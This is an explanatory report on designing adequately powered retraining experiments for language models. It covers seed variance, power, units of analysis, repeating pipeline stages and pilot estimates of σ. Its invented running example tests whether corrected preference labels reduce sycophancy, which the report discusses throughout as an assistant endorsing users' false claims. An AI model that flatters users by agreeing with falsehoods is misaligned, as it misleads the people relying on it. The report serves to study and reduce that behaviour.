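# Designing adequately powered retraining experiments on a tight compute budget

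## What a retraining experiment measures and why one run per condition is not enough

A retraining experiment trains a model again with one change to its training recipe, to measure the effect of that change. Researchers run these experiments on language models when a model behaves badly and they want to know which part of the training is responsible. Training is partly random, so two runs of the same recipe yield different models. Each repetition requires a whole training run, so most of the design work goes into distinguishing the effect of the change from this randomness with the number of runs the budget allows.

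### Preference training and its labels

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages of building a chat assistant. Pre-training teaches a network to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on instructions paired with good responses. Finally, preference-based post-training trains it on comparisons between responses.

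A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. That mark is a preference label. A separate network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores reproduce the raters' choices. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the widely used Bradley–Terry form, in which the probability that raters prefer answer y to answer y′ on prompt x depends only on the gap between the two scores r:

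P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The developer then trains the assistant to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A popular alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the comparisons.

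Errors in the labels can therefore affect the assistant's behavior. One example is sycophancy, which Shapira and colleagues define as endorsing a user's false belief when the prompt signals that belief. If raters tend to prefer the agreeable answer even when the user is wrong, the reward model will score agreement above correction, and training on that reward will produce more agreement.

### Why retrain

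The mechanism is plausible, but researchers disagree about how much of the sycophancy in real assistants it explains. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy in three open model families with three benchmarks, using the checkpoints (saved copies of the model) that the developers released after each training stage. The preference stage raised sycophancy in only 4 of 9 cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 checkpoints and found two behaviours with different origins. Every model already deferred to a claim in the prompt after pre-training. Dropping a stated answer because the user objects was largely absent at that stage but present in every post-trained checkpoint.

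*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined the preference labels in three public datasets. The preferred answers were more often the more agreeable ones, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and this tendency was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

None of this isolates the effect of the labels. Comparing checkpoints shows at which training stage a behaviour appears, but each stage changes the prompts, responses and algorithm as well as the labels. An audit finds a bias in the labels but doesn't show what a model would learn from it; Bhattacharjee and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not train on the labels they graded. Shapira and colleagues complain more generally that the evidence on RLHF and sycophancy is mostly observational and does not separate the causes. Retraining with only the labels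 changed isolates their effect. If the models' average behaviour changes, the labels caused the change, because nothing else differed systematically.

*RLTHF* (2025) describes a retraining experiment on two public preference datasets. The labels that a trained reward model disagreed with were flipped, 25% of one dataset and 20% of the other, and DPO was run on both the original and flipped versions. The win rate against the supervised model rose from 51.0% to 55.7% on assistant conversations and from 59.4% to 60.2% on summaries, but the paper reports only one win rate for each version of the labels. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) accounted for chance more carefully. They first fine-tuned models three times on unchanged data to see how much 32 cognitive biases varied between runs. They then swapped the instruction datasets of two models,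 again with three repetitions. Models that shared a pre-trained network had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data.

### Runs, seeds and evaluation noise

A condition is one version of the training recipe, and the baseline is the unmodified recipe. A run is one complete execution of a recipe and produces one model. The seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, including the order of the training examples, any responses the model samples during training, and the starting values of the adapter. An adapter is a small set of added weights that fine-tuning methods that save compute train without changing the rest of the network.

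Retraining a model with a new seed and everything else unchanged usually gives a somewhat different score. The standard deviation of the scores across such runs is the seed standard deviation, written σ. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) formally describe a benchmark score as one draw of a random variable.

Runs that differ only in their random seed can get very different scores. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained one configuration of a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek with three seeds, and got accuracy scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They had spent weeks interpreting differences between datasets and recipes that were all smaller than this 7.7-point range. Other recipes vary less across seeds. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports seed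 standard deviations between 0.2 and 1.8 points for five training methods on a mathematics test.

Evaluation noise, which is separate, is the variation in the score of one fixed model. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits it into variation from which questions are on the test and variation from which answers the model samples. Wang gives the example of a test of 100 true-or-false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another 52. If a model has an even chance of knowing each question drawn for the test, its score has a standard deviation of 5, so the lead of 2 means very little. A longer test shrinks this noise but not σ, because the seed's effect on the model is fixed before the test begins.

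### An invented example

The following case is invented, and so is every number in it. A developer has an assistant with 8 billion parameters (an 8B model) that endorses users' false claims too often. The developer suspects the preference labels, since an ordinary rater who cannot spot a false claim about tax law may well prefer the answer that agrees with it. There are three candidate conditions:

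- Original labels, the baseline.
- Expert-corrected labels, after specialists have gone through the comparisons and changed the wrong ones.
- Re-collected labels, a control in which ordinary raters label equally many comparisons afresh, without expert help.

The control is necessary because expert correction both changes who judges the answers and adds a second round of judging. New raters may work from clearer instructions or pay more attention. Only a difference between the expert-corrected and the re-collected labels is evidence that the expertise mattered.

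The outcome is the endorsement rate, the percentage of false-claim test prompts on which the assistant endorses the claim. Effects are differences in this rate, in percentage points.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Average endorsement rate with original labels | 30% |
| Seed standard deviation, σ, in every condition | 4 points |
| Smallest effect that matters | 5 points |
| Seed correlation, ρ | 0.6 |
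| Budget | 24 runs |

The seed correlation matters when the developer runs two conditions on the same seeds. A correlation of 0.6 means that a seed with an unusually high endorsement rate under one set of labels tends to have a high rate under the other, though far from always. The test is long enough that evaluation noise adds almost nothing to the 4 points.

### Two score tables

Suppose the developer trains once with the original labels and once with expert-corrected labels, using different seeds. In the first table, the correction has no effect, so both recipes have a true average of 30%. The developer sees only run 1, and the other rows show runs the developer did not do.

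| Run | Original labels | Expert-corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 27 |
| 2 | 26 | 35 |
| 3 | 32 | 32 |
| 4 | 27 | 26 |
| Average | 30 | 30 |

The developer reports that expert correction cut false endorsements by 8 points. In the next table, the correction does lower the true average, from 30% to 25%.

| Run | Original labels | Expert-corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 28 |
| 2 | 35 | 20 |
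| 3 | 27 | 23 |
| 4 | 32 | 29 |
| Average | 30 | 25 |

Here the developer sees a rise of 2 points and abandons a correction that works. (Real averages of four runs would not land on the true values so neatly. They would still wander by about 2 points.)

The observed difference between two runs is the true effect plus the difference between their random errors. With σ at 4 points and independent seeds, the difference between the errors has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, which is larger than the effect the developer is looking for. The developer also can't estimate σ from a single run per condition, because it shows no spread between runs.

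A false positive is a reported effect that does not exist, and a false negative is a real effect that the test misses. Power is the probability that the planned test detects a true effect of a stated size. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* gives 80% as the usual target. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a design detects with a stated power, again usually 80%.

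Bouthillier and colleagues simulated single-run comparisons using variances from five machine-learning tasks. They declared a winner when one run beat the other by about 2σ, a margin typical of published improvements. This rule produced about 10% false positives and missed about 75% of the differences large enough to matter.

In the invented example, 2σ is 8 points. If scores follow a normal distribution, chance alone produces a drop of 8 points or more in about 8% of single-run comparisons, while a true drop of 5 points leads to an observed drop that large only about 30% of the time. The minimum detectable effect under this rule is nearly 13 points.

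Low power also makes positive results less believable. According to *Questionable Research Practices*, the share of positive results that are real is power × R / (power × R + α), where α is the false positive rate and R is the odds, before the study, that an effect exists. If one label correction in five works, R is 0.25. With 30% power and an 8% false positive rate, about half of the reported successes are real. Raising power to 80% and lowering the false positive rate to 5% increases that share to 80%.

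Using one fixed seed for everything is common. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) cites an analysis of 85 language-processing papers in which 24 did so. A fixed seed lets others reproduce the same run, but it doesn't show how results would differ with other seeds. Sharing the seed between conditions also doesn't fully remove seed variation from the comparison when ρ is 0.6.

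Single runs are defensible when the effect is much larger than the noise between runs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) uses one fine-tuned model per setting and reports gaps that are typically 30 to 60 percentage points. It also repeated one setting under an earlier recipe and found a spread that was small next to those gaps, though it cautions that one repeated setting is not a full variance estimate. A developer trying to detect a 5-point effect does not have the same margin over the noise.

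### Why the run is the unit

Sample size is the number of experimental units, so a test with thousands of items does not by itself make the sample large. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* (Reynolds, 2026) defines the experimental unit as the smallest entity to which the researcher can independently assign a treatment. If all four mice in one cage get drug A and all four in another cage get drug B, the sample size is 2. Counting it as 8 is called pseudoreplication, a mistake with a long history in biology.

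*What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) gives an even simpler example. Someone who wants to know whether male mice have heavier brains than female mice could weigh five brains of each sex once, or one brain of each sex five times. Both plans yield ten numbers, but the second compares only two particular mice, and no analysis can turn that into a comparison of the sexes.

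The same authors surveyed 200 studies that treated parent animals and measured the offspring. Only 22% had replicated the right unit, and 46% had committed pseudoreplication. Retraining has the same structure, with the run as the parent and the test items as the offspring. The developer assigns labels to a whole run and can't give one test item the corrected labels and another the original ones, because a single model answers both. Any effect of the seed on that model therefore affects every answer.

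Small error bars can hide variation between training runs. In a second experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model 40 times against an automated judge. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness, one run used a grading rubric that emphasised the value and another used a rubric that suppressed it. Inappropriate agreement was higher under the emphasised rubric in all 20 pairs, by 2.95 points on average. Because this general finding draws on 20 comparisons, it is hard to attribute to chance, though it covers only these deliberately selected values. The 5.98-point gap for supportiveness alone comes from a single pair of runs. The error bars on each condition were calculated by resampling 3,328 test prompts, so they don't show how much the result would change with another seed.

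The unit of analysis depends on the claim. For someone choosing between two finished models, more test items are the right use of the budget, because they show how those two models behave. The developer in the example wants to know how expert-corrected labels affect any model the recipe produces, including next month's. For that question, 24 runs give 24 observations, whether the test has 500 items or 50,000.

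## Defining the comparison: the outcome, the smallest effect that matters and the stages to repeat

Before the first run, the developer has to decide which quantity the experiment estimates, which score measures it, how large an effect would change a decision, and how much of the training pipeline each run repeats. These choices determine what those 24 observations describe. Leaving them until afterwards is risky, because someone who can pick among several scores after seeing the results will often find one that moved in the direction they hoped for.

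### The quantity to estimate

Statisticians call the quantity that a study sets out to estimate its estimand. In a retraining experiment the estimand is an average over runs, nearly all of which nobody will ever do. *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* (2026) defines it as a model's expected performance over repeated training runs, so a comparison of two recipes is a difference between two such expectations. For the developer in the example it is

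Δ = E[Y(expert-corrected, s)] − E[Y(original, s)]

where Y is the endorsement rate of the assistant that a run produces, s is the seed, and E is the average over all the seeds the developer could have used. Putting "re-collected" in place of "original" gives the comparison that isolates the experts' contribution.

The formula is incomplete until the developer specifies the model (this 8B assistant), the data pool (these prompts and responses, judged by these raters) and the recipe (this training method, this learning rate, this number of steps). The claim applies only to those choices. If Δ is −5 points for this model, it could still be −1 for a model that is already more accurate on tax law, and running more seeds on this model would not show the difference.

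*Why2Speak* (2026) shows how far single runs can stray from such an average. It trained models with two reward objectives, three seeds each, and measured a "dependence gap" for each model against that model's own control tests. The gaps were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 for one objective, and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 for the other. All six were statistically significant, including the negative one, but each test applied to only one trained model. The six runs are weak evidence about the objectives, because the two averages differ by about 0.06 while the first objective's runs span 0.18.

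The average may also be unlike any typical run. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues) plots repeated runs of one algorithm on a simple driving task. The average agent needs about 425 steps to reach the goal, but most agents need about 500 and a smaller group needs only 250. If label correction worked by preventing an occasional disastrous run, the developer might care more about how often disasters happen than about the mean. But a small experiment can't measure that frequency well. If one run in ten fails, there is a 43% chance of seeing no failures in a condition with eight runs. The developer therefore keeps the mean as the estimand and plots every run so that a lopsided distribution is visible.

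### One primary outcome

The primary outcome is the single score that the main conclusion will be based on. The developer could record a continuous measure for each run, such as the endorsement rate, or a pass/fail verdict, where the assistant passes if its rate is below a set threshold. Verdicts are easy to explain to management, but runs at 21% and 35% both count as the same failure.

Suppose expert correction lowers the true average from 30% to 25%, scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation (σ) of 4 points, and seeds are independent. The number of runs needed grows with the square of the ratio of σ to the difference in averages.

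| Outcome for each run | Original labels | Expert-corrected labels | Difference | Standard deviation of the difference between two runs | Runs needed, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement rate | 30% | 25% | 5 points | 5.7 points | 1 |
| Pass if below 27.5% | 27% pass | 73% pass | 47 points | 62 points | 1.4 |
| Pass if below 20% | 0.6% pass | 11% pass | 10 points | 32 points | 8 |

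The best available bar is 27.5%, but it still requires 40% more runs, and the developer would have to know both averages in advance to choose it. A bar at 20%, which a company might pick because it is a round number, needs about eight times as many runs, since almost every run fails under either set of labels. (The large-sample formula behind these figures is rough for the last row.) *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents in a grid world, compares candidate metrics by their noise share, which is the fraction of the variance between runs' scores that comes from evaluation noise. The section on analysis returns to this study's yes/no verdicts.

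The endorsement rate is built from yes/no judgments, one per answer, but averaging them over a long test gives a continuous measure. The developer could get a finer measure by recording the probability the assistant assigns to agreeing, but that probability isn't always a good stand-in for behaviour. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score whether it could answer a question, then updated its knowledge three times. They left the part of the model that produced the score unchanged after the first update. Between the first update and the third, the chance that a question the model got right outscored one it got wrong fell only from 0.798 to 0.754. Yet among the questions it got wrong, the share it claimed it could answer, using a score cut-off of 0.5, rose from 45.5% to 75.2%. A user of that model would encounter those false claims.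 The endorsement rate likewise measures what users would see, so the developer keeps it as the primary outcome and records the probabilities as a secondary one.

σ depends on the outcome as well as the training recipe, so the choice between a pooled score and its parts also matters. *CaveBench* (2026) reports scores on physical-reasoning questions that involve one to six events, with two seeds for each of two preference-training methods. Both runs of one method scored 57.2% overall. The two runs of the other scored 47.8% and 50.3% overall, but 35.0% and 41.5% on the four-event questions and an identical 14.5% on the six-event questions. Two runs per method are far too few to estimate σ, but they show how a pooled score can hide where seeds disagree.

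The primary outcome is the endorsement rate over all false-claim prompts, with the mix of topics settled beforehand. A correction might work on tax law and not on medicine, but a score for tax law alone would rest on fewer items and might have a σ well above 4 points. The plan should also include how often the assistant rejects true claims as a secondary outcome, because an assistant that contradicts everybody would score well on the primary one.

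### The smallest effect that matters

The 5-point threshold should come from the decision the experiment will inform, not from the compute budget. A drop from 30% to 25% means 50 fewer false endorsements per 1,000 such prompts, or one in six of the current total. If the developer would pay for expensive specialists to get that improvement but not a smaller one, then 5 points is the smallest effect that matters. If 24 runs can't detect a 5-point drop, the experiment is too small, and raising the threshold to 8 points would make the plan look better without fixing that.

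Bouthillier and colleagues instead call a difference meaningful when a run of recipe A has at least a 75% probability of beating a run of recipe B. With σ at 4 points and independent seeds, that threshold corresponds to a true difference of 3.8 points. The rule is convenient for comparing benchmarks whose scores have no natural unit, and it separated published improvements from noise fairly well in their five tasks. It suits the developer less because the threshold rises with σ. If σ doubled, the threshold would be 7.6 points, although each false endorsement would do users the same harm.

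A threshold for planning is also a poor cut-off for the observed result. If the true drop is exactly 5 points, the observed average will be below 5 half the time, however many runs the developer does. In an extreme case, Bouthillier and colleagues simulated averaging 50 runs per method and declaring a winner only when the averages differed by about 2σ. False positives stayed below 5%, but the rule missed about 90% of the meaningful differences. Differences count as meaningful from about 0.95σ under the 75% standard, so many of them are below the cut-off, and more runs make it more certain that the rule will miss them. The 5-point threshold should determine how many runs to plan for, while the statistical test's cut-off should shrink as the number of runs grows.

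Many experimenters skip this reasoning and plan the main experiment around the effect they see in a small pilot. Suppose the developer runs two seeds per condition and the true drop is 5 points. The observed drop then has a standard deviation of 4 points, so about one pilot in six will show a drop of 9 points or more, and another one in six will show 1 point or less. A developer who sees a 9-point drop and plans enough runs to detect it with 80% power will have only about 34% power to detect the true 5-point drop, and a developer who sees a 1-point drop will probably give up.

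Selection makes this worse. If the developer goes ahead only when the pilot shows a drop of at least 5 points, the pilots that lead to a main experiment will show an average drop of 8.2 points. Even a perfect measurement of the effect wouldn't establish the smallest effect that matters, because the size of an effect doesn't determine whether it is worth paying for. Pilots are more useful for estimating σ.

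### Which stages to repeat

The developer's pipeline has several random steps. It draws comparisons from the pool, trains a reward model on them, and then trains the assistant against the reward model from a starting checkpoint. The last step is usually called policy training, because the model that writes the answers is called the policy. An experimenter short of compute may train one reward model per condition and repeat only the policy training. The runs in each condition then have different seeds and scores and look like a proper sample, even though they all share one reward model.

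Take a pipeline with an upstream stage and a downstream stage, and suppose that their random effects are independent and add up. Let σ_U² be the variance from the upstream stage and σ_D² the variance from the downstream stage. If the developer trains a upstream models and then b downstream models from each, the average for the condition has variance

σ_U² / a + σ_D² / (ab)

Repeating only the last stage means a = 1, so the variance becomes σ_U² + σ_D²/b. Increasing b does not reduce σ_U². The spread between runs does not show it either, because every run in the condition has the same upstream error and the spread reflects only σ_D.

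Suppose that 12 of the example's 16 units of variance (σ² = 4²) came from the reward model and 4 from policy training. This split, like the rest of the example, is invented. With eight assistants per condition, the developer could arrange the training in four ways.

| Reward models per condition | Assistants per reward model | Variance of the condition's average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
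| 1 | 8 | 12.5 | 3.5 points |
| 2 | 4 | 6.5 | 2.5 points |
| 4 | 2 | 3.5 | 1.9 points |
| 8 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.4 points |

In the first row, the standard deviation across the eight assistants is only 2 points, which suggests a standard error of 0.7 for their average, but the true standard error is five times larger. If the developer compared two conditions this way with an ordinary t-test at the 5% level, the difference would be statistically significant about two-thirds of the time even if the labels had no effect.

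For a given number of assistants, training a separate reward model for each always gives an estimate at least as precise as sharing reward models between them. Sharing makes sense only when training a reward model takes so much compute that reusing it allows the developer to train many more assistants. The developer still needs more than one reward model per condition.

### How much variance comes from upstream

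Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues (2026), in *GSLM2*, measured both terms in a two-stage speech system. An encoder learns to turn recorded speech into a sequence of discrete units, and a language model then learns to predict those units. The researchers trained eight encoders with different seeds and a language model on each, keeping the language model's seed fixed. They then trained eight language models on one of the encoders, varying only the language model's seed. Finally, they repeated one language-model training run eight times with the same seeds and settings to see how much the results still varied.

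The table gives standard deviations in percentage points of accuracy. They are pooled over versions of the system that take their units from different encoder layers, except those in the last column, which come from one layer.

| Test | Encoder | Language model | Both retrained | Nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real words against invented ones | 0.99 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Grammatical against ungrammatical sentences | 0.97 | 0.38 | 1.04 | 0.09 |
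| Story endings, easier version | 1.05 | 0.60 | 1.21 | 0.15 |
| Story endings, harder version | 0.88 | 0.62 | 1.08 | 0.07 |

The encoder's share of the variance ranged from about 67% on the harder story endings to 98% on the test of real words. Repeating only the language model would have given a standard deviation of 0.16 on the word test, a sixth of the actual value.

The same experimenters found that an older recipe for the encoder gave a standard deviation of 2.50 on the word test, compared with 0.99 for the new one, so a variance estimated from one recipe can be badly wrong for another. Their estimates come from eight runs per setting on small language models and assume that the two stages' effects add. They also trained the encoder from scratch, whereas a reward model usually starts from a pre-trained network and so has less room to vary. The 67% to 98% range is therefore a poor estimate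 of the reward model's share in the developer's pipeline, though it is still a reason to repeat the upstream stage.

Fu and colleagues' pipeline has three fine-tuning stages. They repeated the last stage with three seeds from one shared result of the first two, and the score for judging answerability had a standard deviation of 0.003. Four independent runs of the first two stages had varied by 0.009. They state that the 0.003 depends on the shared starting point and does not measure variation in the full pipeline. It is unknown how much of the 0.009 would remain after the last stage, since further training might shrink or widen the differences between starting points.

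### Randomising many sources at once

Bouthillier and colleagues studied this problem more generally, using five machine-learning tasks: two in vision, two in language and one in predicting how protein fragments bind. For each task, they varied each source of randomness across 200 seeds while holding the others fixed. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights, which is what most people do when they "run several seeds", generally caused less than half as much. Changing the order of the training examples had about the same effect as changing the initial weights, as did retuning the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) from scratch.

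Applying the data result to preference labels requires care, because each resampling changed the test items as well as the training items. The paper attributes most of the resulting variance to the limited size of the test set. In this report's terms, that variance is largely evaluation noise, which the developer's long test has already made small.

Their account of what goes wrong when sources stay fixed carries over better. Runs that share a fixed choice are correlated. If V is the variance of a single run and c the average correlation between runs, the average of k runs has variance

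V/k + ((k − 1)/k) × c × V

This is the earlier formula rewritten with c as the upstream share of the variance. In the invented split, c is 12/16, or 0.75. As k grows, the variance approaches cV, so training more assistants from one reward model can never give more precision than 1/c, or about 1.33, fully independent runs.

In the measurements, averaging up to 100 runs that varied only the initial weights was never more precise than averaging two runs in which everything varied, including hyperparameter tuning. Varying only the data was equivalent to between 2 and 10 of those fully varied runs, depending on the task, and varying everything except the tuning was equivalent to between 2 and 100. Varying everything except the tuning took 21 hours of computation for 100 runs, the same as varying only the initial weights. Repeating the tuning for every run took 1,070 hours.

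This is a reason for the developer to change every stage at once. If a run draws new comparisons and trains a new reward model and a new assistant, the developer can't tell which stage caused its deviation, but doesn't need to know that to estimate Δ.

### Reward models trained again

There is little direct evidence on reward models so far. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), reward models trained with five seeds had a standard deviation of about 0.011 in their overall score on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. The standard deviation was 0.072 on one component, which tests subtle differences between answers. Sycophancy labels may depend on such differences, so the larger figure is more relevant here.

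*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that share a partly trained network and differ in their final scoring layer. Although they were trained on the same data, they gave different rewards to the same prompt and answer. Fully independent reward models would probably disagree more. But comparing raw rewards can overstate the disagreement that matters. Under the Bradley–Terry form, only the difference between the rewards for two answers to the same prompt matters, so two models can differ by a constant on every answer and still prefer the same ones.

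A small spread in benchmark scores doesn't guarantee a small spread in the assistants either. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) compares different reward models, not different seeds of one, and finds that the most accurate wasn't necessarily the most effective for training. Which one worked best also depended on the model being trained. The stages therefore interact, so a formula that adds their variances is an approximation. Training a new reward model for every assistant avoids the problem, because the spread between complete runs includes any interaction between the stages that the developer repeats.

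### The example's plan

The general rule is to repeat whatever would differ the next time someone used the recipe, and to keep fixed whatever is specified in the claim.

| Source of randomness | Developer's choice | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used for training | New draw from the pool in each run | Covers other draws from this pool, but not new raters |
| Reward model | New initial weights and data order in each run | Covers reward models trained by this recipe |
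| Starting checkpoint | Same in every run | Covers this checkpoint only |
| Policy training | New adapter weights, prompt order and sampled responses in each run | Covers assistants trained by this recipe |

Drawing new comparisons requires no extra training if the pool holds more of them than one run uses. But drawing them can't show what a different panel of specialists would have decided, because all the expert corrections come from one panel.

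Holding the starting checkpoint fixed is less harmful than holding the reward model fixed. All three conditions begin from the same checkpoint, so a checkpoint that is unusually prone to agree raises all three averages and largely cancels in the comparison, though correction may still work better from some checkpoints than from others. The effects of a particular reward model don't cancel this way, because each condition must train its own on its own labels. Pairing removes part of the difference by giving those reward models the same seeds. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) treats starting checkpoints as a robustness check separate from seeds. The developer can sensibly do the same, because it expects next month's assistant to start from the same checkpoint. A team that redoes supervised fine-tuning for every release should repeat that stage too.

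The same study suggests that the training method affects how much randomness the last stage adds. DPO generally made results less sensitive to the seed. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which the model learns from its own sampled responses, may add variation because different seeds lead to different responses and therefore different rewards.

### Checking what the seed controls

All of this assumes that changing the seed changes the steps on the list. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, Liu and Wu (2026) trained each of their main image-and-text models with seeds 1, 2 and 3. The seed set the initial weights and the random dropping of connections during training, but a configuration error kept it from reaching the code that shuffles the data, so all three runs saw the training examples in the same order. Liu and Wu disclose this and call their standard deviations a lower bound on the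 full seed variation. That is right on average, but an estimate from three runs can also be higher than the full variation. One line of code that sets every random number generator just before training starts would fix the error.

It helps to write down exactly what a seed controls. Kirouane and Petrocheilos specify that their seeds set the adapter's initial weights and the order of the data, and that the model always produced its most likely next word during testing, so any spread in scores between seeds came from training.

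Hardware and software differences, which random seeds don't control, can also affect a comparison. Bouthillier and colleagues got different results with different GPU models and versions of the training software, so they kept both constant within each task. The developer should do the same. If the software has changed since last spring, the assistant released then can't serve as one of the baseline runs.

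Before their main experiments, Bouthillier and colleagues tried five seeds for each source of randomness and ran each seed five times, interrupting and resuming some runs. They found many bugs this way. The developer can do a shorter version with almost no compute by starting a few runs and stopping each after a few steps. Two runs with the same seed should have the same comparisons in the same order, the same initial weights and nearly the same first responses. Runs with different seeds should differ in all of these, in both the reward model's training and the assistant's.

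## Measuring run-to-run variation before the main experiment

The number of runs the developer needs depends on σ, the seed standard deviation. The invented example sets σ at 4 points, but a real developer would have to estimate it from a pilot, a small set of runs done before the main experiment. The pilot repeats the baseline recipe on the same software and hardware, scores every run on the same test, and changes only the seed at each stage that the main experiment will repeat. If the recipe and software stay the same afterwards, the pilot runs can also serve as baseline runs in the main experiment, so they need not add to the total compute.

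### From run scores to σ

Suppose five baseline runs have endorsement rates of 25%, 35%, 31%, 27% and 32%. For k runs with scores Yᵢ and average Ȳ, the sample standard deviation is

s = √[ Σ(Yᵢ − Ȳ)² / (k − 1) ]

The average here is 30 and the squared deviations add up to 64, so s is √(64/4), or 4 points.

This figure includes some evaluation noise. When every run answers the same prompts, an unusually tricky set of prompts raises all the scores together and adds nothing to s. The remaining noise comes from prompts on which the runs differ. Wang measures it with the paired variance, the variance of the difference between two models' answers to the same question. Dividing by the number of prompts N gives the noise in the gap between two scores, and half of that belongs to each run:

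σ² ≈ s² − Var(A − B) / 2N

A and B are two runs' answers to the same prompt, scored 1 for an endorsement and 0 otherwise. The developer averages Var(A − B) over all pairs of runs. For yes/no verdicts, Var(A − B) is close to the share of prompts on which the two runs disagree. If that share is 24% and the test has 2,000 prompts, the correction is 0.6 squared points, which lowers the estimate of σ from 4.0 to 3.9. With 100 prompts, the correction would be 12 squared points, and if the true σ were 4, evaluation noise would make up over 40% of the variance in the pilot.

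The developer can use the subtraction to judge whether a longer test would help. It matters less for choosing the number of runs. If the main experiment uses the same test, its scores will contain the same noise, so s is the right figure to plan with.

On short tests the noise can be as large as the seed variation. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) rescored fixed models with three sampling seeds. The scores had standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.8 points on a set of 83 mathematics problems and 0.7 to 1.2 points on a set of 30, even though each score averaged 32 answers per problem. Three training runs had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. In such cases the subtraction can give a negative number, which means that the pilot can't separate σ from the noise, not that σ is zero.

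### The Greek fine-tune

Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran the pilot for their 35-billion-parameter Greek reasoning model last. Their fine-tuned models had scored no better than the original, so they built several new datasets before running it. The table gives fuller results for the three seeds, each tested on the same 1,000 questions.

| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers missing the requested final line | Reasoning in Greek |
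|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 100% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 100% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 100% |

The standard deviation is 4.4 points. Because the 7.7-point range exceeded every recipe effect they had been interpreting, they withdrew or corrected five written conclusions. Their largest single-run difference was 6.3 points, and they calculated that testing it properly would have taken about 11 runs per recipe.

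One accuracy difference was larger than run-to-run variation would easily explain. Across 15 separately trained models, the six that saw only reasoning examples averaged 73.6, while the nine that went on to a second phase of mixed data averaged 66.7. This 6.9-point gap is also smaller than the 7.7-point range, but averages vary less than single runs. If σ is 4.4, the difference between an average of six runs and an average of nine has a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, a third of the observed gap. A permutation test, which reshuffles the recipe names among the runs, gave p = 0.0008. However, the 15 runs used different versions of the dataset. When the test reshuffled names only within a version, p rose to 0.125, and the lowest value it could have given was 0.0625.

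The noise also undermines the claim that selecting training examples by quality "does nothing", which is based on one run with selected examples (69.5) and one with random examples (69.0). If σ for that recipe is also about 4.4, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 6.2 points, so selection could easily help or hurt by several points.

### How uncertain the estimate is

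Three runs say little about σ. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points around their 4.4. The interval comes from the chi-square distribution, which describes a sum of squared independent normal variables. If run scores are normally distributed, the quantity

(k − 1)s² / σ²

follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. It therefore lies between that distribution's 2.5% point and its 97.5% point with 95% probability. Solving for σ gives

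s × √[(k − 1) / χ²₀.₉₇₅] ≤ σ ≤ s × √[(k − 1) / χ²₀.₀₂₅]

With three runs, the two chi-square points are 7.38 and 0.0506, so the 95% confidence limits for the true standard deviation are 0.52s and 6.3s, where s is the sample standard deviation. For s = 4.4, this gives the published interval, about 2.3 to 28.

| Runs in the pilot | Lower limit | Upper limit | Interval if s is 4 points | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
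| 3 | 0.52s | 6.29s | 2.1 to 25.1 | 23.1 points |
| 5 | 0.60s | 2.87s | 2.4 to 11.5 | 9.1 points |
| 10 | 0.69s | 1.83s | 2.8 to 7.3 | 4.6 points |

Small pilots also tend to underestimate σ. About 63% of three-run pilots give an s below the true σ, and 22% give less than half of it. Because the number of runs needed grows with the square of σ, a developer whose estimate is half the true value will plan a quarter of the necessary runs. With five pilot runs, the chance of getting less than half the true value falls to 9%.

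### What other studies measured

In other post-training studies from 2026, run-to-run variation ranges from almost none to more than the Greek study found. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8B model three times with GRPO, and the three runs averaged 50.22, 50.16 and 49.50 over six mathematics tests. In *Why2Speak*, which also used GRPO on an 8B model, the measured effect changed sign between seeds.

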